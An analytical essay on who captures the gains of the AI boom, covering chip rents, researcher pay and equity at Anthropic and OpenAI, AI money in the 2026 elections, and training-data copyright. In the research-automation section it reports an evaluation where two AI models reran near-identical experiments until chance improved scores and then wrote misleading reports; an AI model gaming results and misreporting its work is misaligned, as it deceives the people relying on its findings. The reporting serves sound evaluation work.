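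Anthropic can leave too. In November it declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for about $5 an hour each, below the market rate of $6.53. At $5, the chips would bring in at most about $183 million a month, or 6% of the full $3.1 billion. Losing Anthropic altogether would hurt SpaceX far more, because Anthropic is its largest customer and Parekh credits the AI business with SpaceX's first profit as a public company.

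### The case for much higher rents

SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, chip rents can rise a long way before customers cut back. A company that can rent a chip for $5 an hour and do $100 worth of work with it will want more chips. So will its competitors, and they will bid up the rent until it approaches $100 or new chips arrive.

The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner expects an AI chip to rent for hundreds of dollars an hour. In a letter to his investors, he predicts that AI systems will speed up AI research, leading to better systems that raise the value of a chip-hour again. His record and interests call for some caution. His fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, and the letter backs Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). SemiAnalysis also has an interest, because it helps to arrange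 rentals.

The argument's weak point is that rent depends on the least valuable job that still gets a chip. In a market with 1,000 chips, 200 jobs worth $100 an hour each and several thousand worth $4, the average job that gets a chip is worth $23.20, almost six times the rent. The rent stays at $4 because only 200 jobs are worth more than that, too few to use all the chips. It would jump only if there were more $100 jobs than chips. That could happen if AI agents became able to do most office work, but high average returns on today's tools don't show that this is close.

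Competition among AI companies also keeps the value of the work from reaching the chip owners. AI companies charge by the token, and *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged during 2026 while chip rents rose. Cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down. An economist at the payments company Ramp told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending the most.

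EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) found that the extra use raised monthly spending by only 8%. If that is typical, customers are getting much of the benefit and AI companies have less money to bid for chips. Still, spending that rose 8% every month would grow 2.5-fold in a year.

### How new chips would wear down a tenfold rise

Suppose that total spending on computing suddenly rises tenfold and stays there. The price of a fixed amount of computing, such as the work an H100 does in an hour, is total spending divided by the amount available. If capacity grows g-fold each year, then after t years

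price = old price × 10/gᵗ

The price returns to its old level when gᵗ = 10, after ln 10/ln g years. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows equally fast, the price will take about two and a half years to fall back.

| Growth in capacity per year | Years until the old price returns | Extra rent per unit of computing meanwhile, in years of the old rent |
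|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (chip sales in 2023) | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 2.5-fold (chip sales now) | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 16.5 |
| 1.25-fold | 10.3 | 30.0 |

Even a brief jump would make existing owners rich. A chip that used to rent for $2 an hour ($17,520 a year) would earn about $128,000 extra before the price fell back, if it stayed rented throughout.

In the slower rows, something other than money limits supply. A shortage of memory, or of the packaging capacity that joins memory to processors, would reduce the number of finished chips. A shortage of electricity would leave finished chips in warehouses, although newer chips do more work per watt. JPMorgan's forecast implies that 43% more chips will be sold in 2027 than in 2026. For the total computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold, the average chip would have to be about 1.75 times as powerful.

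The calculation also assumes that total spending stays the same as the price falls. If spending kept growing by half each year after the jump, the price would take four and a half years to return to its earlier level. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, as fast as capacity, the price would never return. But high rents encourage chipmakers and data-centre builders to expand faster, as the sixfold growth of 2023 suggests.

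### Economic models of an AI boom

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) tries to infer from investment how large a boom companies expect. It starts from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. It assumes that the companies expect the last dollar they invest to just pay for itself. In its model, the best amount of AI capital rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity, and planned investment through 2027 makes sense only if productivity has jumped by a factor of about 2.7.

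They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. Depending on how many of these jumps occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to economic growth by 2030 and makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy. With two more jumps, the sector's productivity would be about 20 times its original level.

This method treats companies' optimism as evidence. If the companies are investing because they fear falling behind, or are wrong, the productivity jump may be much smaller. Wachter and Wachter also use dollars spent as a measure of real equipment, without adjusting for general inflation or the steep rise in server prices. Part of the 2026 spending covers higher memory prices and higher profit margins rather than extra computing.

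In the model, the return that investors demand on shares rises by about 3.5 percentage points, mostly because the future becomes riskier. If the discount rate on an asset paying 10 a year forever rose by that much, from 10% to 13.5%, its price would fall from 100 to 74. A boom could therefore increase AI owners' share of wealth partly by lowering the price of assets held by people who own no AI assets.

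Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, asks what happens if investors are too optimistic. In his model, high share prices lead companies to build more AI capital, which does work that people used to do. Income shifts to the owners of capital, who save more of it, and this gradually pushes interest rates down. If companies have built enough before share prices fall, the low rates keep the larger stock of capital worth maintaining; otherwise, the economy slides back.

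In the high-capital outcome, workers earn higher wages but receive a smaller share of total income. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, a starting share of two thirds falls to one third. Investors bear the loss when prices fall, so a crash in AI shares could wipe out some fortunes while leaving capital owners as a group with more of the economy's income.

Caballero offers illustrations rather than forecasts. His model fits railways better than chips because it assumes that all capital wears out at one steady rate. AI chips may be out of date within a few years, so a long pause in investment after a crash could undo much of the build-up, though buildings and power lines would remain.

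### How control of chips becomes power

Governments can decide who gets chips, as China does with rare earths. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has also charged for exceptions. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from certain chips sold in China, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

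Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

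Withholding chips costs the seller's side far more than the few million dollars of yttrium sales that China gave up. Internetua reports that researchers at an investment bank expect the new rule to cut Nvidia's sales by up to $66 billion in 2027. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell many of the withheld chips to other customers, so the policy costs less during a shortage than in a glut.

Companies can shut out competitors by reserving capacity. BCG finds that customers have committed to about 92% of new data-centre capacity before it is built, and that only 1% of existing space is vacant. Yet some clusters that businesses own or rent are in use only 5% of the time. BCG's explanation is that AI companies reserve more chips than they need because a shortage could stop them from building their next model. Whatever the motive, a start-up can't rent the reserved chips unless the holder sublets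 them.

An owner can also stop renting out its chips and use them itself. If a chip-hour could do $100 of work, a company with its own AI models would have little reason to rent it out for less. It might refuse even $100 from a direct competitor, for the same reason a mobile carrier overpays for spectrum to keep a newcomer out. A rental market that looks competitive at $5 an hour could mostly disappear when chips mattered most.

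### Why chips may give less lasting power

High rents lead manufacturers to make more chips. Each chip also has to compete with better ones roughly every two years, whereas Montana's copper ore was still as good ten years after Daly's miners found it. SpaceX cut its prices just before a large new generation of Nvidia chips, when its short leases gave it good reason to find new tenants quickly. The H100's recovery in 2026 shows that an old chip can regain value during a shortage, but its owner still has to replace it eventually.

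Cheaper AI models also weaken chip owners' power. When a model needs half as many chip-hours for the same task, a company with few chips can do twice as much with them. The Ramp economist says businesses already get a lot of work out of fairly cheap models. Cheaper models help AI users more than those who want to build the most advanced systems, because frontier developers tend to use any savings to build a larger model.

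Having to replace chips so often also favours whoever can afford to keep doing it. A family could live off a copper mine for generations without buying another, but staying among the largest owners of computing power takes tens of billions of dollars every year. Wachter and Wachter's five companies were on course to spend about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, and few others could match them. A fall in rents might bankrupt some indebted neoclouds and let these companies buy their data centres cheaply, just as surviving memory makers gained from earlier busts.

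## AI researchers, founders and their shares

A company that spends billions of dollars a year on chips also needs researchers who can decide what to run on them. In 2025 and 2026, employers bid up the pay of a small group of these researchers, while shares in the companies they worked for rose much faster than their pay. Some of these people became rich enough to fund elections and charities. The staff of one company had already shown that they could overrule its board.

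### An asset that can resign

A researcher can't sell her skill the way an owner can sell a mine, but she can take it to another employer. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, which has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, so her current employer can't easily stop her. She isn't allowed to take files, but she does take her knowledge of which experiments failed.

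When such a skill becomes more valuable, the person who has it gets the money directly. At Butte, by contrast, the rent from copper went to whoever owned the claims, and the miners got wages. But the owner in the opening section could sell half of an asset at 420 before the price collapsed, while a researcher has to earn her money year by year unless an employer pays her in advance.

### Why a small difference in skill can be worth millions

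The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why slightly better performers can earn far more than their rivals. Several mediocre singers are a poor substitute for one great singer, and a recording lets the great singer reach millions of people with no extra effort. In AI research, the amount of compute is like the size of the singer's audience, because a good decision about how to train a model takes the same effort whether the company applies it to one chip or to 100,000.

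Suppose researcher A gets 2% more useful work out of any amount of compute than researcher B. A is then worth $200 million a year more than B to a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute, but only $20 million more to a second company that spends $1 billion. The second company will offer A up to $20 million more than B. The first must at least match that, but it has no reason to pay the full $200 million. If the second company raises its spending to $10 billion, the two will bid A's premium up to about $200 million, although A is no better at the job than before.

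So A's pay depends on how much compute the second-highest bidder has, and one rich newcomer can reprice the whole market. The example is exaggerated, because few researchers influence everything their employer runs, and employers can't measure a 2% difference, so they judge researchers by reputation and published papers. Employers may also hire a competitor's researcher to learn how the competitor works or to weaken it, so a huge offer is poor evidence that the researcher is much better than others.

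### Meta's offers

In June 2025, Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs and began recruiting from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Lutz (2025) compared its offers with the pay of professional athletes and the heads of the largest American companies. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a *New York Times* report that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, got a deal worth $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year.

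Wired reported Meta pay packages of up to $300 million over four years, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A Meta spokesman called such statements false. The individual figures therefore come from reporters' sources rather than from Meta, though pay clearly rose steeply. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, from the same company, adds that Meta compensated recruits for shares they would lose by leaving their old employers, so part of each package replaced gains on shares rather than paying for skill.

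Companies also paid billions to hire a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Most of Windsurf's staff stayed, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the company within days. A licence can avoid some of the government review that a merger would face. It also makes it hard to tell how much the buyer paid for the people, because the payment covers technology too and much of it goes to investors.

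### Shares at Anthropic and OpenAI

Staff at the leading AI start-ups receive much of their pay in shares. If an engineer accepts a job that pays $1 million in shares, and the price rises tenfold before she can sell, only $1 million of the resulting $10 million is pay for her skill. The other $9 million comes from holding the shares, and nearly all of it is a windfall, because one engineer among thousands hardly affects the price. Less of a founder's gain is a windfall, because the founder built the company and took the risk that it would fail.

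Anthropic's value can be followed through its share sales:

| When | Event | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic buys back shares from staff | $61.5 billion |
| Early 2026 | Outside investors buy shares from staff | $350 billion |
| May–June 2026 | Private funding round | $965 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | Initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share | about $1.5 trillion |

Fortune (2026) dates the first valuation to March 2025, so Anthropic's value rose nearly sixteenfold in little more than a year. Some of the increase was money that investors put in. Anthropic had raised a total of $141 billion by October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

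In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, staff could sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* describes the next, much larger sale, in which investors offered to buy $5–6 billion of shares. Many employees kept their shares, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026), and within months the company's valuation had more than doubled.

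The seven co-founders who left OpenAI to start Anthropic gained the most. Each owns about 240 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the IPO price, each stake was worth about $20 billion, or 80 times Deitke's reported package. The shares fell from $97.17 at the first day's close to $87.64 two trading days later, which took more than $2 billion off each founder's stake.

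OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Enable $14 Billion Employee Liquidity Through Tender Offers* (Miller, 2026) reports that more than 600 people took part and that 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Those 75 received about a third of the money, and the other sellers averaged about $8 million each. When OpenAI restructured that month, it said that investors and current and former employees together held 47% of the company, worth $235 billion at that valuation, but did not say how much of this belonged to staff. Sam Altman, its chief executive, received no shares in the restructuring.

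### The OpenAI staff letter

Altman's lack of shares matters because his staff had kept him in power two years earlier. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The Information put OpenAI's total staff at about 770. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

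OpenAI's board had the formal power to overrule even the investors, whose profits the company then capped, but it couldn't run an AI company without researchers. One resignation would have been a nuisance, but if nine tenths of the staff had left, the board would have had little to control.

The threat also depended on Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job and, according to the letter, had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Seven hundred researchers threatening to leave would have had much less influence without access to chips. Employees also had a financial reason to sign, because Altman's dismissal had put at risk an upcoming sale of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Nobody can say how many signed out of loyalty and how many for the money. The letter restored Altman's power but gave the staff no lasting say in how he used it.

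Staff can use the same threat to restrain managers. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video after thousands of its employees protested. But in February 2025 it dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

### Control without most of the shares

Anthropic has written some of the staff's informal power into its rules. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's registration statement (2026) creates a single "Class F" share for a company the co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although the founders own about 10% of Anthropic. Employees get a separate special class of shares that votes on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes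 these as tie-breaking votes. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

The Class F share pays no dividends and has no other economic rights, so its votes don't depend on how many ordinary shares the founders keep. They could give away most of their wealth and still control just over half of those votes.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates) supplied most of the AI industry's election spending. The larger, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president,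 Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an effort to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a related advocacy group. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections. The limit may matter less than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for policy work and ask other donors to fund campaigns. Montana's new law would restrict election spending in the state by companies but not by their founders.

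Leading the Future's disclosure was incomplete. The super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where one candidate was Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total for the two networks, $21.3 million. Bores's loss is hard to attribute to the spending, because his supporters outspent his opponents almost two to one and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on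 AI safety.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

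These results resemble Montana's, where mine owners often lost when the whole electorate voted on a clear question. But money can have effects even when it doesn't change who wins. Donations in safe seats may get donors the attention of candidates who would have won anyway, and a state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill.

The elections also tested very little of the new wealth. The $79 million is less than 0.1% of what the seven Anthropic founders' shares were worth at the IPO, which came two weeks after the vote. Most shareholders can't sell until spring 2027, and the founders must hold many of their shares for up to a year. The 2028 elections will be the first in which most of this money can be spent.

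### Giving shares away

Many of Anthropic's newly rich employees have promised to give much of their wealth away. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes a programme in which about half the staff take part. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share from newer staff. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, at $95 a share. Anthropic has more than 2,500 employees (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*), so the average participant has pledged roughly $18 million. Other shareholders pay for the match, as Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

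Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Together with the staff pledges and the match, these shares were worth about $144 billion on 23 November, nearly a quarter of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. The co-founders separately promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, but the registration statement calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

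Charitable giving is a poor way to gain influence over a senator, but it can determine which research institutes and campaign groups exist. Giving away 5% of the $144 billion each year, the rate US law requires of most private foundations, would provide about $7 billion a year. Donor-advised funds, where some employees are likely to put their shares, have no such minimum. More than a thousand employees will make these decisions, so this wealth is less concentrated than one founder's fortune of the same size.

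Anthropic's own giving deserves more suspicion. The company owns the Public Benefit Fund outright and has not yet explained in detail how it will govern the fund. It has separately promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. Economists who hope for some of that money have a reason to soften their criticism of a company that sells software to do people's work, even if nobody at Anthropic asks them to.

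### Can AI replace the researchers?

High pay normally attracts more people to a profession, but training a good researcher takes years. AI models that do research could increase the supply of research labor much faster. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, and that Claude handles the incremental work between big shifts in approach. Anthropic has an interest in that claim, so independent tests are more useful.

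*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. In each of eight tasks, the model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts tried every task under the same limits, and the best human attempt was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the humans' results with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

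This is almost exactly the skill in the superstar example, because choosing experiments twice as well is worth as much as having twice the compute. The models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, not adjusted for compute, have doubled every 14.6 months.

The tasks were easier to judge than real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models also didn't have to choose which problem to work on. None of the 540 final submissions classified in the study contained a truly new method. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this result reflects the tasks as much as the models.

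*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and appeared to have copied older ideas. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still didn't fully match it.

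The two studies together suggest that AI can already do a well-defined part of the job cheaply, while people are still needed to find new ideas and check whether a result is real. That could raise the best researchers' pay for a while. If AI agents let one researcher direct ten times as many experiments, her judgement affects ten times as much compute, and a 2% advantage is worth ten times as much. Employers would need fewer people and compete harder for the ones they kept.

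If models then learned to supply the judgement too, the premium could disappear within one model generation. At a 10% discount rate, $10 million a year is worth about $94 million over a thirty-year career but only $25 million if it stops after three years. A researcher who expects this has reason to ask for as much as possible in advance.

### Who would gain if researchers became cheap

What researchers are paid for their skill is most at risk if AI research succeeds, but those who own shares have some protection, because cheaper research could raise their company's profits just as their pay fell. The shares are most at risk if the business disappoints. Axios' *AI concentration is everywhere* warns that investors will quickly mark down AI companies if AI can't earn enough to justify its cost.

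The main winners would be the people who control the models and the compute. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Start-ups and universities could rent AI with the same skill for a few hundred dollars a run, but they would still need chips for their experiments, and a company with a hundred times as many chips could run a hundred times as many experiments.

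Executives would also have less to fear from their staff. It might be easier for a board to dismiss a popular chief executive, or for a chief executive to take a contract that employees found abhorrent. Models can also refuse work, as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both did with one of the eight TasteVal tasks. But the company that trains a model has a large say in what it will refuse, more than any employer has ever had over its researchers.

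## Training data

Training data is the text, images, recordings and other examples from which a model learns. AI developers spend heavily on chips and researchers, but they have copied most of their training data without paying for it. In the past few years, some owners of large archives have begun to charge. How much they can charge depends on whether a company needs permission to train a model on other people's work, which American courts haven't settled.

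### How data differs from oil and chips

Economists call training data non-rival because many companies can use it without using it up. A thousand companies can train on the same novel, whereas only one can use a given GPU-hour. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) starts from the fact that many firms can use one person's medical records or driving data at the same time. Suppose ten carmakers each have a million hours of driving video, and that ten times as much video would make any of them 15% more productive. If they share, all ten get the gain and none loses any video.

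Firms that own data may still hoard it because a competitor with the same data could take their customers, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. When consumers own their data in this model, they weigh the loss of privacy against the payment and sell to many firms, which brings the economy close to the best possible outcome. Strict legal limits on using data protect privacy but can do even more economic harm than hoarding. Jones and Tonetti's *Consumers should own their data* suggests that Tesla drivers would pay more for their cars but could earn back some of the extra by selling their driving data to several companies.

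CGO's *Is data nonrivalrous*, an article from a Utah research centre, objects that these results depend on how the model defines data and rivalry. This is a fair point, because a firm can lose sales when a competitor gets the same data, even though its own copy is intact. Types of data also differ in how they are produced, since drivers generate data just by driving to work, while fewer people will write novels if nobody pays for them.

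The value of an archive also depends on what else the buyer has. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $1 billion from a model trained on any eight of ten similar news archives. The developer can do without any one archive, so no single owner can charge much. But if one company buys three of them, only seven remain elsewhere, and the company can demand a large part of the billion for supplying the eighth. Mergers among owners could therefore raise the price of data a great deal even if the amount of data stays the same.

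A lot of data is also free or nearly free. Developers copy public web pages automatically. Anthropic bought print books, scanned them and destroyed the originals, which Judge Alsup allowed in *Order on Fair Use* (2025), even though authors receive nothing from sales of used copies.

### What buyers have paid

Few sellers publish their prices, and some of the best-known figures come from journalists' sources.

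| Seller and buyer | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, several buyers (January 2024) | $203 million over two to three years | Reddit's stock market filing |
| News Corp, OpenAI (May 2024) | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits | Press report |
| HarperCollins, an AI company (November 2024) | $5,000 a book for three years, half of it for the author | Authors who received the offer; the publisher confirmed only the deal |
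| *New York Times*, Amazon (May 2025) | $20–25 million a year | Press report |
| Wiley, several buyers (year to April 2025) | $40 million | Wiley's results |

These sums are small even for the sellers. Reddit expected at least $66.4 million from its deals in 2024, about 5% of its revenue that year, and Amazon's reported payment to the *New York Times* is about 1% of the newspaper's revenue. News deals often let a chatbot show or summarise current articles too, so the price of training rights alone is unclear.

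The largest confirmed payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which a federal court approved on 20 July 2026. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book. Owners claimed payment for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Subtracting about $102 million in lawyers' fees leaves nearly $3,200 per claimed book before other costs. Many authors will share that amount with their publishers.

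Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, paid to end claims over its past copying of the books on the list, not to license them for training. It has to destroy the pirated files, and authors can still sue over its future conduct or over what its models write. US law sets damages for infringement at $750 to $150,000 a work, so Anthropic could in theory have faced a bill of $72 billion. The settlement therefore reflects the risk of losing at trial much more than the value of a book to a model. Anthropic says that none of the pirated files were in the training data of any model it has sold.

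Developers also pay for new data. They hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult tasks and rules for grading the answers. Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at over $85 an hour on average. That comes to about $550 million a year, several times what Reddit, News Corp and the *New York Times* combined were getting from the deals above. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces for training AI agents, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. Most of this money is pay for new work, so it is not a windfall.

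### Why the law is the likeliest trigger

Developers already use old archives as training data, and the owners can't create a shortage by withholding text that developers have already copied. A sudden repricing would therefore most likely come from a change in legal rights. Suppose an archive could earn $20 million a year from training licences if developers needed permission, and nothing if they didn't. At a 10% discount rate, the right to charge is worth $200 million if it is certain. While investors give it a 25% chance, it is worth $50 million, and a final ruling for the owners would quadruple that price in a day.

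In the United States, the legal question is whether training counts as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to training on books and ruled for AI companies within days of each other.

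In the case against Anthropic, Judge Alsup found that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The authors suing the company argued that AI models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared their argument to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said copyright law does not protect authors from that sort of competition.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard thirteen authors' case against Meta, called the school comparison inapt because one person with an AI model could produce countless competing works. He thought this "market dilution" could defeat a fair use defence. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* explains that he ruled for Meta only because the authors had offered too little evidence of it. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes his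 warning that "in many circumstances it will be illegal" to train on protected works without permission.

Both judges refused to count lost licence fees as harm. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the law doesn't entitle authors to it. The argument for counting these fees risks being circular, since licences are worth money only if developers need permission, which is what the judges were deciding. Evidence of lost book sales avoids this problem. The law firm Skadden expects such evidence, and evidence of models reproducing protected text, to be critical in later cases (*Fair Use and AI Training*, 2025).

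### The ROSS decision and the OpenAI cases

Rights holders won the first American appeal on AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a search tool for lawyers. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 practice questions with sample answers, using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use.

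Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw and advertised against it at similar prices. Its tool only found passages in existing judgments and wrote nothing of its own. A chatbot trained on millions of books is much less of a substitute for any one of them. The decision binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in New York or California, where most of the large cases are.

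Lawyers expect to test the Third Circuit's reasoning in other cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't cover wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search on the headnotes, so it had the same reason to keep them from a competitor as the firms in Jones and Tonetti's model.

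The combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft matter more for prices, because they involve chatbots, books and news. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that in September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide the fair use question without a trial. The companies argue that their models learn from the works instead of reproducing them. The publishers say OpenAI copied their works without a licence in order to build competing products.

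Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. Publishers, record companies and screenwriters' unions supported the plaintiffs. OpenAI's supporters included technology trade groups and one of its investors, Khosla Ventures, but also library associations with no obvious financial stake. Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and directors, joined a brief that took no side but argued that training licences are workable. This argument helps the plaintiffs because it counters the claim that paying everyone would be impossible.

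The losing side will almost certainly appeal, so archive prices would probably move in several steps. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits that month. American rulings also don't bind other countries. Japan allows most training without permission, and the European Union allows commercial training unless the copyright owner objects. A developer could move some of its training abroad, though it might still face claims over what its models write for American customers.

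### Who would gain if training needed permission

Large publishers and record companies would most obviously benefit. An AI company can license 100,000 books from one publisher, but negotiating with 100,000 authors might cost more than the books are worth to it. Meta tried to license books and gave up because it was harder than expected. Authors who hold their own rights would need an organisation to bargain for them, and that organisation could become powerful in the same way as the owner of the three news archives.

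On platforms such as Reddit, users keep the copyright in their posts but let the platform license them to others, so the platform gets the licensing fees. Reddit also depends less on the fair use rulings, because it can block automated copying and sue over breaches of its terms. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic on such grounds without claiming copyright infringement. Google and Meta, which own YouTube and Facebook, have less need to sell data because they can use it to train their own models and keep it from competitors.

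The established AI companies would pay most of the bill, but some of them could end up stronger. Suppose every developer had to spend $2 billion a year on licences. That would raise the costs of a company spending $50 billion a year by 4%, while a start-up with a budget of $500 million would need $2.5 billion, five times as much. Unless a court ordered their destruction, the established companies would also keep the models they had already trained on free data, much as early radio stations kept frequencies that later entrants had to buy.

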